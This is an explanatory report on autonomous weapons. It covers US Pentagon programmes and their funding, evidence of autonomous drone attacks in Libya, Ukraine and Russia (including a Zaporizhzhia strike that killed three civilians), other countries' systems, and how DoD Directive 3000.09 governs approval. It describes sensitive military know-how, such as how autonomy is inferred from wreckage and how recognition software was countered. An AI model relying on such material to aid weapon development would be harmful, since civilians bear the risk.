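DAWG started as a division of Special Operations Command, under Lieutenant General Francis Donovan. Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* reports that it focused on larger one-way attack drones, which fly into their targets and explode, because distances in the Pacific are much greater than on the Ukrainian front. A separate programme, Drone Dominance, covered small drones for front-line units. Paparo said his forces were testing DAWG's systems at secure sites outside the western Pacific, in simulations and live exercises.

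In mid-2026 Hegseth put nearly all drone programmes under one official, the direct reporting portfolio manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). The new office took over DAWG, DIU and a counter-drone task force, and Military Times describes its job as overseeing development, procurement, fielding and upkeep. It covers small and medium-sized aerial drones, unmanned boats and submarines, and counter-drone weapons, but not the Pentagon's biggest acquisition programmes or the Navy's current medium-sized unmanned ships.

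On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, along with Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare for it. Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the project with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who had developed unmanned boats and aircraft. They will try out a way of buying weapons in which troops, engineers and companies revise designs together in short cycles. Hegseth wants the Pentagon to choose which systems to expand based on how they perform in exercises and, when possible, in combat. Combat is the most realistic test, but errors there can kill civilians or friendly troops.

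The Army followed within a day. *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026) reports that the Army's acting secretary ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and the appointment of a single official to buy autonomous equipment. The National Law Review adds that the Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal 2028. These are plans, and the order is not evidence that any of the equipment works.

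The Pentagon's own bodies have different powers, and Congress controls different parts of each:

| Body | Start | What it may do | What it needs from Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | August 2023 | Set priorities and clear obstacles; the services did the buying | Money, and consent to move larger sums between budget lines |
| DAWG | 2025 | Develop, test and buy larger attack drones and coordination software | Money |
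| Portfolio manager for unmanned systems | Mid-2026 | Oversee most drone and counter-drone programmes and recommend spending | Money, most of which goes to the services |
| Project Agincourt | 30 September 2026 | Plan the new command and try out a new way of buying | Any new legal powers for the command |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Planned by 1 October 2027 | Nothing yet; Hegseth wants it to have powers like those of a service | Senate approval of its commander, start-up money, and probably a law on its budget and buying powers |

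Sources disagree about whether the president can create the command alone. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) says that it requires authorisation in law. The National Law Review says that existing law lets the president establish such a command if he notifies Congress within 60 days, and gives the example of US Space Command, which Donald Trump re-established in 2019. That precedent makes this reading more convincing, but the Senate would still have to confirm the four-star officer in charge. The command may also need a new law to have its own budget and buy its own equipment, as Special Operations Command does.

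Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had put a command for autonomous systems into its version of the annual defence policy bill, months before Hegseth's announcement. The committee's command would have its own budget line, dedicated career paths and authority over operational testing, but less power to buy equipment than Hegseth has proposed. The House had no matching provision, and negotiators were still working on a joint text in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

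The Pentagon is going ahead anyway. A 30 November memo from West and Strasiser, obtained by Vincent, gives the department until 31 December to discuss the command's powers with Congress and until 7 January 2027 to send Trump its choice of commander. If Congress passes no law, the memo says, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The command could then open on time using powers Hegseth already holds, but he cannot give it money that Congress has not approved.

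### The money

DAWG received about $226 million for fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. For fiscal 2027, the Trump administration requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Only $1 billion of that was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority.

The administration chose this route partly for practical reasons. Defense One points out that DAWG had too few contracting officers, lawyers and managers to commit $54.6 billion within a year, but reconciliation money would have stayed available for up to five. Much of the total would have paid for production, maintenance and training. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) lists the same $53.6 billion under Drone Dominance, which includes small drones that pilots fly by video.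 The request is therefore a poor measure of how much the United States planned to spend on autonomous weapons specifically.

By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither the reconciliation bill nor a regular defence budget for 2027. A stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, according to *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request* (Rainey, 2026). If that law treats DAWG in the usual way, the group can spend at roughly its 2026 rate.

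Committees in both chambers have proposed much more than that, but only a fraction of the request. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* lists $1 billion for DAWG. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Senate committee's bill includes an additional $3 billion. If that is added to the $1 billion in the regular request, DAWG would have $4 billion, about 18 times its 2026 budget and 7% of what the administration requested.

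The committees proposed more money for drones but objected to the method of funding. House appropriators called the plan "risky and uncoordinated" because the military needs to buy weapons every year and a reconciliation bill provides money only once. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* likewise says that progress on drones and other priorities depends on steady annual increases.

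The reconciliation bill had little chance by then. Santaliz's *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (2026) reported on 19 November that House Republicans would not pass the $350 billion package without spending cuts elsewhere, and Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January. In early December, Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* described the effort as apparently at a dead end, though Trump still insisted on the full amount.

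The money to start the new command was to come from the same bill, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026). Legal 500 sees a growing risk that the Pentagon will operate on stopgap funding for all of fiscal 2027, as it did in 2025 during Replicator's second year.

### Attack drones and boats

The Pentagon has nevertheless fielded a good deal of equipment. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* relays the department's count of its 2026 deliveries to Central Command, which covers the Middle East: more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, more than 100 unmanned boats and submarines, and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems. Only about 1,400 of these are drones or vessels of the kind that Replicator promised, though the department speaks of thousands of systems. The count is still firmer than any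 public number Replicator produced. But it is the department's own figure, and it covers deliveries, not how many of the weapons troops fired or how well they worked.

The best-known of the new attack drones is LUCAS, the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System. A squadron equipped with it had reached the Middle East by late November 2025. The department's 2026 figure covers all one-way attack drones, and ExecutiveGov does not report how many were LUCAS.

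The Pentagon has chosen Shield AI to integrate its Hivemind software, which has already flown a drone wingman, into the LUCAS drone. Defense One reports the choice as a sign that DAWG wants software it can load onto any cheap drone, so that it can change the airframe without redeveloping the autonomy software. The announcement covers integration and does not show that LUCAS has attacked anything under Hivemind's control.

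Defense One describes Hivemind as pilot software but does not say whether the Pentagon intends it to make the LUCAS drones semi-autonomous or autonomous. They would be semi-autonomous if Hivemind only kept a group of them together or changed their route to a target that a person had chosen, and autonomous if Hivemind could pick a different target after launch.

Less is known about the boats. The department says its unmanned vessels are for reconnaissance and strikes. The failed drills during Replicator show that some boats carried software for identifying targets, but not whether that software was ever allowed to start an attack. A pilot usually picks the target for small drones like those bought through Drone Dominance.

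Drone wingmen are a separate, more expensive effort that appears to fall outside the portfolio manager's remit. People have directed the Air Force's two designs in tests so far, but those tests don't show how much freedom a wingman would have in a war, when jamming could cut it off from the fighter it accompanies.

### Software that gives orders to a swarm

DAWG's other main project is what the Pentagon calls orchestration, software that turns a commander's instruction into tasks for many machines. The $100 million contest that DAWG and DIU opened in January 2026 is part of this work. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, has said that DAWG works alongside private companies, tests orchestration tools live and passes on feedback from combat. The Pentagon has announced and tested such tools, but public evidence does not show that it has bought one that works reliably across a large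 mixed force.

Suppose a commander says, "Search this stretch of coast for missile launchers and report what you find." The software first has to turn the sentence into a map area, a type of object and a list of permitted actions. It then divides the coast among the drones and translates each drone's task into the format that drone accepts.

If the software lost the instruction to report and treated the task as an attack, the drones could destroy whatever they found, even if they worked perfectly. A person can catch such errors by checking the plan before the drones set off, if the display shows the limits on the drones' actions as clearly as their routes.

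The same software could direct semi-autonomous or autonomous weapons, and the commander's instruction does not indicate which. Defense One reports that some lawmakers doubt whether Directive 3000.09 is adequate for deployment on this scale. The article calls keeping a human in the loop for thousands of drones at once a "mathematical impossibility".

That overstates a real difficulty. An operator who spent ten seconds on each of 1,000 proposed targets would need nearly three hours. Twenty operators could finish in under ten minutes, or a commander could spread the attacks over a longer period. But swarms appeal to the Pentagon because they need fewer people and less time, and either choice would give up some of that advantage. Ten seconds may also be too short for an operator to notice a wrong target.

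## What have other armed forces built and used?

Ukraine and Russia both use drones that steer themselves into a target after a pilot has chosen it, and both have tested drones that choose their own targets. China has displayed swarms and uncrewed combat jets but has no combat record with them. Israel, Turkey, South Korea and Britain have developed weapons that could search for targets or fire without a person approving each shot. It is much harder to establish whether any of these weapons has killed someone without a person's approval, because an autonomous attack usually looks the same to observers as a piloted one.

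### How outsiders can tell whether an attack was autonomous

Investigators usually start with the wreckage. A drone without an antenna cannot have been piloted by radio, though it may have trailed a fibre-optic cable or flown to coordinates entered before launch. A camera and an onboard computer show that the drone could process images, but not whether it did so to follow landmarks, track a target chosen by a pilot, or search for a target itself.

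Intact software is more informative. Investigators who can read it may learn which objects the developers trained the drone to recognise and whether it had to wait for a person's approval. Unless the drone also kept a log, they learn only what it could have done, not what it did on its last flight. Recordings of radio traffic can help by showing whether anyone was in contact with the drone when it attacked.

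Statements are weaker evidence because nearly everyone who makes them has something to gain. Makers want to sell an advanced product, users want to avoid blame, and a country under attack wants the world to take notice. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), considers a contractor's marketing about as credible as a denial from a force that has broken the rules. It warns that even taking the weapon apart will not always reveal what it can do.

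Accidents are also poor evidence that a weapon is autonomous. *Βρετανία* (2026), an article in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, illustrates the risks of autonomous weapons with two Ukrainian drones that hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake in May 2026. But a drone that has gone off course can also hit the wrong country, without selecting a target.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

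The best-known disputed case involves the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor Turkish drone that dives into its target and explodes. A person can fly it, or it can steer itself using its camera. Its maker, STM, advertised onboard machine-learning software for use against vehicles and people.

In 2020 the forces of Libya's UN-backed government, with Turkish help, drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, reported in two now-famous sentences that either armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2 had then "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. The panel said the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to their operators, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

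News outlets around the world then suggested that robots had hunted people on their own for the first time. But the panel did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or that any had attacked with its link switched off. Its wording could also describe attacks by ordinary piloted drones. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (June 2021) pointed out that the panel had not reported any deaths from the Kargu-2.

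A Verge article, which Rešlová reproduces for a legal casebook in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, added to the confusion by quoting the panel as saying that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties". Those words come from the panel's next paragraph, where they describe the losses of Pantsir air-defence systems.

The panel's evidence was also thin on this point. For its account of the fighting, it listed confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two think-tank papers, its own analysis and comments on social media. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, from a French defence site, notes that war and the pandemic forced the panel to work mostly remotely. It argues that the panel could hardly have established that the drones were flying on their own without equipment to intercept their radio signals.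 The panel had stronger evidence that the weapon was present. It listed a transfer of Kargu-2s, identified on 27 May 2020, as an embargo violation and held Turkey responsible.

STM denied that its Kargu-2 drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher on drone warfare, wrote in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) that the Kargu-2 can attack people autonomously, but that outsiders don't know whether it did so in Libya. He told The Verge that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not it is operating autonomously. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more sceptical, and noted that artillery and rockets were firing in the same battle, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

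The public evidence probably supports nothing stronger than Kallenborn's position, and even his claim about what the drone can do relies heavily on STM's advertising. Libya is therefore poor evidence of how autonomous weapons behave in war, though it is a much better illustration of how hard it would be to enforce a rule against them.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Ukraine's use of AI in attack drones is much better documented, partly because most of it is less controversial. *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* (VTC News, Vietnam, 2026) describes a typical attack in 2025 near the village of Borysivka. A reconnaissance drone spotted signs of a Russian drone crew in some abandoned warehouses. Two Ukrainian pilots attacked with ordinary drones, but both failed because of jamming. A third pilot, who goes by Lipa, used a Bumblebee, a quadcopter that can complete its attack without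 a pilot. His navigator confirmed the building by comparing the camera image with a digital map. Lipa locked on to it and flipped a switch. The Bumblebee lost contact near the ground, but kept the building in view and hit its outer wall.

People chose the target throughout, so this was a semi-autonomous attack. By spring 2025, Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions, according to the manufacturer's documents, and pilots say the total has since multiplied. Two Russian technical intelligence reports on a damaged Bumblebee concluded that the technology would be effective. Russia has less reason than the manufacturer to exaggerate the drone's effectiveness, but engineers cannot measure how often it hits by studying a captured prototype.

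A drone can lose its link because of its own maneuvers as well as jamming. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian article based on Business Insider's reporting, quotes a former drone operator about the Hornet, which communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal. When a Hornet dives steeply or turns sharply, its antenna can lose the satellite, but lock-on lets it finish the attack.

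The most widely quoted figures on effectiveness come from CSIS. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), CSIS found that terminal guidance raised the share of small attack drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Crews therefore needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two sets of numbers roughly agree. If each drone has an independent chance *p* of hitting, a crew needs 1/*p* drones on average for one hit:

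- at 10–20%, between 5 and 10 drones
- at 70–80%, between 1.3 and 1.4 drones

These figures come from dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not from a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. The manufacturers have a product to sell, and crews may have saved the more expensive drones for clear targets in good weather, which would exaggerate the software's benefit. A hit means only that the drone reached the object the pilot chose, which may have been the wrong target.

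Other developers were much less enthusiastic. The Institute for the Study of War quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years and in May 2025 still called the technology "raw". He said it usually worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but small quadcopters had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away. The much longer recognition ranges that CSIS reports probably reflect better cameras and software. Terminal guidance clearly helps in some conditions, but the 70–80% figure cannot be generalised to every drone that has it.

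In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the roughly two million drones it produced that year. Many units relied instead on fibre-optic drones, which need no advanced software because their cable cannot be jammed. Fully piloted drones still caused most casualties at the start of 2026, according to VTC News.

### Brave1 and the private developers

Much of the software comes from private companies whose products fit several types of drone. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a terminal guidance module for $50 to $100. At that price, an army can afford to add guidance to drones it expects to lose. Another system, VGI-9, can follow vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour, according to The Decoder's summary of CSIS's work.

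Brave1, the government platform that connects such companies with military units, has also backed more ambitious designs. In May 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, announced a "mothership" drone developed through Brave1. He said it could carry two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres, and that the system could find and strike aircraft or air defences on its own. Three days earlier, a Ukrainian start-up had reported the first autonomous missions of a similar drone, the GOGOL-M. The Institute for the Study of War said it was unclear how effective or autonomous these drones were because they were still being tested.

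On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked bomber bases with drones it had smuggled into Russia in lorries. Ukraine says it hit 41 aircraft. According to the account in Dnes.bg, some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along planned routes, and their warheads armed or fired automatically when they detected their targets. People had picked the bases and probably the aircraft types long in advance. The public description isn't detailed enough to show whether a drone without a link could choose any bomber that fitted its training. If it could, it was selecting a target within that limit.

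### Ukrainian drones that choose their own targets

In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, told New Scientist about a test near Bakhmut roughly two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that in the test ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy whatever they came across, and that two Russian soldiers died. If this is true, it may be the clearest known case of a machine killing people it had selected on its own.

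The evidence is weak, however, and comes from a one-off test. Сизов (2026) explains in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, a Ukrainian account of the same interview, that the drones lost contact with their operators after entering the area. The developers later found destroyed equipment and dead soldiers there and attributed both to the drones. Nobody has published footage of the drones choosing those targets, and other weapons are in constant use on that front.

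More recent tests are easier to date, but few details are available. Fedorov, who had since become defence minister and then lost that post, told The New York Times in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. Its targets were fuel stores and military equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. As a minister responsible for the tests, Fedorov is a more reliable source on whether they took place than on their results.

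According to most recent accounts, people still choose nearly all targets, but sources differ in what they mean by autonomy. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, published by the Ukrainian news agency UNN in September 2026, one expert says it is too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons because the operator will still be needed. He then describes an operator guiding a drone to the right area, where it searches for and identifies the target itself, even without contact. Under the US definition, that drone is an autonomous weapon if nobody has selected the particular target. He also warns that an error on a 200-kilometre flight could make such a drone a danger to civilians or friendly troops.

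### What Russian wreckage shows

Russia began using drones that lock on to a target in 2023, starting with the Lancet-3 loitering munition. Early results were poor. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Western experts doubted that it could reliably recognise objects. The swerve suggests that software was steering, but it does not show whether a person or the software chose the vehicle.

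In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert described a newer Russian drone that flew in groups of up to six, with wings painted in different colours so that the drones could recognise one another. He said it navigated by terrain, chose targets itself and needed no approval to strike, and that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day. The drone he described resembles the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia has used in combat since February 2025.

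Ukraine's military intelligence agency took apart a Russian V2U drone and found a Jetson Orin, a small computer that Nvidia makes for robots, on a Chinese circuit board. The drone also contained American, Japanese and Swiss parts. IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports the agency's finding that the drone navigates by camera, probably to avoid relying on satellites. The V2U plausibly selects targets too, but the parts alone cannot prove it, because terrain navigation would need a similar camera and computer.

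Ukrainian officials have since reported the Jetson Orin in three other Russian weapons: the MS001, an upgraded version of the Shahed attack drone; the S-71M cruise missile; and the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes a Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, as saying that the MS001 "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands". The presence of the computer is far from enough to show that the drone can do this.

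Keeping these Nvidia computers out of Russian weapons would be difficult because the cheapest version costs $249 and resellers stock it widely. Nvidia says it does not sell them in Russia. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the one in the S-71M dated from March 2025, long after the West had imposed sweeping export restrictions.

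### The Zaporizhzhia attack

The strongest public evidence of a drone choosing its own target comes from an attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone flew towards the station, hit a wall and exploded, killing two men and a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets. Kramer (2026) reported in The New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station and pick the exact target there itself, most likely propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a targeting system.

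Here investigators had the kinds of evidence missing in Libya. The drone was one of about six, and Ukrainian air defenders detected no radio signals from any of them. The Molniyas recovered in the city had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contacting an operator. The computers were not encrypted, so investigators could read the stored terrain images and the code, which showed that the developers had trained the drones to recognise and attack objects such as propane tanks.

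Even so, the evidence has gaps, and almost all of it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the exiled Russian news outlet, notes that the New York Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Times reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones that had failed to explode. Nvidia confirmed the model of those computers from the photographs, but this does not establish what the software did.

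How much the drone decided is also debatable. Investigators' description of the code better fits a drone set to hit any propane tank it could find nearby, in which case nobody had selected the tank. That would make the Molniya an autonomous weapon, though one with a very small search area. If the target was instead the petrol station, a person had selected it and the drone only chose where to hit it.

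The three people died because the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its way to the station, not because the software mistook them for a target. A pilot with a working video link might have saved them, but better target recognition would not have. Humans chose to attack a civilian petrol station. Local officials say Russia has repeatedly used autonomous drones against fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres there.

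Zaporizhzhia has responded by putting up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting. Residents have also propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to keep recognition software from identifying the tanks. If that works, a drone that nobody can call off may fly on to something else.

### China

Chinese strategists expect war to become "intelligentized", with AI helping to gather information, plan operations and control weapons faster than people could alone. China's 2019 defence white paper described this kind of war as "on the horizon". The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has been working towards it with swarms and larger aircraft.

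CETC, a Chinese state-owned electronics company, flew a swarm of 119 small fixed-wing drones in 2017. In 2020 it released a video of a lorry launching loitering munitions from a block of 48 tubes. The PLA displayed several uncrewed combat jets at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. That November, its air force released footage of the GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone, flying with a crewed J-20 fighter.

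This is good evidence that Chinese companies can build the aircraft and launch many drones at once, but very weak evidence of autonomy. Viewers of an official video can't tell how many takes it needed, whether people on the ground were steering, or how the swarm would cope with jamming. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no wreckage from combat to examine either.

Chinese military writers are uncertain about the technology. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The writers worried about poor data, vulnerable networks, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust AI systems in combat. In July 2025, three writers in PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, warned that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately and called for research into the legal and ethical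 problems.

These articles are not official policy, and researchers who want more funding have reason to emphasise what is missing. Most of those Bresnick reviewed also predate the latest AI models. Still, they make it harder to argue that China has no doubts about autonomous weapons and that its rivals must therefore drop their own doubts. The Communist Party's insistence on control over the army could either discourage or encourage the use of such weapons, since leaders may distrust a machine that acts without orders, or prefer it to officers whose loyalty they doubt.

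### Israel and South Korea

Israel's radar-hunting Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, is the clearest case of an autonomous weapon designed for attack. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, calls it "an autonomous weapon for all weather". The Verge says it can loiter for up to nine hours, while some other accounts say two and a half, probably because they describe different versions. Loitering time matters because a radar crew can hide from the Harpy by switching off its radar, but must then stop tracking aircraft for as long as the weapon might be overhead.

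The UN panel listed a Harpy among the weapons that reached the government's side in Libya, but the listing does not show what the Harpy attacked. Israel has also used AI to list possible targets in Gaza, most controversially with Lavender, which is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon.

South Korea's best-documented example is the Super aEgis II, a turret with a heavy machine gun that the company DoDAAM introduced in 2010. Its cameras can detect and track people at night from more than a kilometre away. DoDAAM's engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the first version could fire automatically, but that every customer had asked for safeguards. The company then changed it so that an operator had to enter a password and approve the shot.

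The BBC's account shows that buyers do not always want as much autonomy as a company can offer. There is time for a warning and a human decision at a guard post, unlike on a ship under missile attack. But the safeguard is in software, so a later owner might remove it without visibly changing the gun.

### Britain

Britain has reduced the autonomy of one of its missiles, Brimstone. The original version, which entered service in 2005, could search an area for armoured vehicles with its own radar after launch. British rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to pick the target, so the manufacturer added a laser seeker that lets the crew mark the target. The radar mode remained useful against columns of tanks.

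Newer programmes are mostly meant to find targets and pass them to weapons faster. The 2025 Strategic Defence Review promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. The Army tested an early version of such a network, Asgard, in Estonia in 2025. These projects do not have to include autonomous weapons, but they would supply much of what such weapons need.

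At the end of May 2026, the Financial Times reported that British officials were considering whether to let machines choose targets. Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that it should be possible to remove the human from the process when necessary, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) quotes the reason given to the Financial Times: "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop."

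Britain's 2022 policy requires only human involvement appropriate to the circumstances. The idea would therefore be a smaller change than Semafor implies by describing it as lifting a requirement that people always choose targets. Carns said that his view was consistent with the policy, and that some British missiles could already find and engage targets with limited human intervention. His remarks are good evidence that a minister wanted to keep the option open, but not that Britain had decided to use it.

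The government has since changed, and Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the new government has "doubled down" on military AI. Iain Overton, of the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, is more critical. His *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) objects to secrecy, weak safeguards and dependence on private contractors, and his *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) adds that the Ministry of Defence fails to record civilian harm. This objection should also trouble supporters of the technology, because without a record of how many civilians British attacks kill now, the ministry could not show that AI had made its attacks more accurate.

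### The main systems compared

The last column rates how well public evidence supports the description of the human role.

| System and country | Function | Human role | Best public evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumblebee and similar drones, Ukraine | Steer to the target after the link is lost | Person selects the target | Pilots' accounts and Russian analysis of a captured drone, relayed by VTC News | High |
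| Quadcopters in the Bakhmut test, Ukraine | Search an area and attack | None after the drones entered the area | Developer's account, relayed by Сизов | Low |
| V2U, Russia | Navigate by terrain and attack, sometimes in groups | Reportedly none in target selection | Ukrainian teardown, relayed by Tom's Hardware | Medium to low |
| Molniya with Jetson Orin, Russia | Fly to a set place and attack objects of a learned type | Person sets the place; drone picks the object | Wreckage, code and lack of radio signals, reported by Kramer | Medium |
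| GJ-11 and swarms, China | Attack, and fly with crewed jets or in groups | Unknown | Official footage | Low |
| Harpy, Israel | Loiter and attack radars | Person sets the area; weapon can pick the radar | Its design and the maker's description, in Rešlová | High for the design; little on individual attacks |
| Kargu-2, Turkey | Dive into vehicles or people | Unknown in Libya; a person can fly it | UN Panel of Experts on Libya | High that it was there; low that it attacked autonomously |
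| Super aEgis II, South Korea | Guard a fixed area | Operator approves the shot | Engineers' account to the BBC | Medium |
| Brimstone, Britain | Attack vehicles from aircraft | Crew marks the target, or the missile searches a set area | Its design and service history | High for the design |

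## What rules do armed forces set for their own autonomous weapons?

The United States lets its armed forces develop and use autonomous weapons, but most new ones need approval from three senior officials before development starts and again before troops receive them. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of this policy, Directive 3000.09, by early September. No public report of a new text had appeared by early December, so the 2023 version still appears to be in force. Britain has rules that cover all military AI. China has published a diplomatic position on autonomous weapons, but no comparable rules for its own forces. International law also requires many states to check whether each new weapon is lawful, but each government does its own check.

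### A new drone under Directive 3000.09

Suppose a company offers the US Army a small attack drone. The drone flies to an area 10 kilometres across, looks for lorries that carry anti-aircraft missiles, and dives into any it recognises. It has no radio link after launch. This is an autonomous weapon because nobody selects the particular lorry it attacks.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed drones, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, or anything that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion probably exempts most decision-support software, even software that draws up a weapon's target list. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole software-driven kill chain as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

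The missile-hunting drone is armed and guides itself, so the directive applies. Whether it also needs the special review by senior officials depends on its design and intended use. Small changes can alter the answer:

| Version of the weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks only a lorry that an operator has selected | No | Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode |
| The same drone, with a switch that lets it hunt by itself | Yes | It has an autonomous mode |
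| Hunts any missile lorry in an area while an operator watches | Yes | Supervised, but used for attack |
| Defends a staffed base against incoming missiles while an operator watches | No | Supervised local defence against objects |
| Defends the same base against infantry while an operator watches | Yes | The exemption covers objects, not people |
| Finds and jams enemy radars without damaging them | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |

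The exemption for local defence fits weapons such as the Phalanx. A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Exempt weapons still need ordinary testing and a legal review, and procurement officials have to record why a weapon is exempt before development and again before fielding. A commander who wants to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption needs the senior approval first.

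The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the missile-hunting drone before formal development. Before it is fielded, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman must all approve it.

The Army has to test the drone between the two decisions. The directive requires enough evidence to be confident that the drone works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, so testers would need decoys, camouflage and civilian lorries as well as target lorries parked in the open. The drone must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must either break off or ask an operator for instructions, and a drone with no link can only break off. The directive also requires protection against hacking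 and tampering, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and continued monitoring once the drone is in service.

The directive leaves the thresholds for risk and reliability to officials and sets no maximum error rate, so two competent teams could apply it to the same drone and accept different numbers of wrongly targeted lorries.

Software updates are harder to handle. The drone needs both approvals again if its algorithms, targets, missions, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures become substantially different from what the officials reviewed. But developers may change learned software very often, as the team behind the X-62A test jet did almost daily. Treating every change as substantial would halt such work, but if no change counted, a weapon could become very different from the one officials approved.

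*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review when there is an "urgent military need". The services' duty to arrange a legal review is in a separate part of the directive.

### Why the directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons

The directive sets out how the department may acquire autonomous weapons but does not list any forbidden ones. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

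The US Defense Department's standard of appropriate human judgment is flexible by design. A warship's crew may exercise enough judgment by switching on the Phalanx gun when missiles are likely, but the same involvement could be far too little for a drone over a town. Requiring a person to approve every shot would rule out some of the least controversial autonomous weapons along with the most dangerous. A list of banned designs would also soon be out of date.

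The drawback is that officials decide what counts as appropriate for weapons their own department wants. The standard doesn't rule out any particular weapon, so whether officials approve the missile-hunting drone could depend on how cautious they are.

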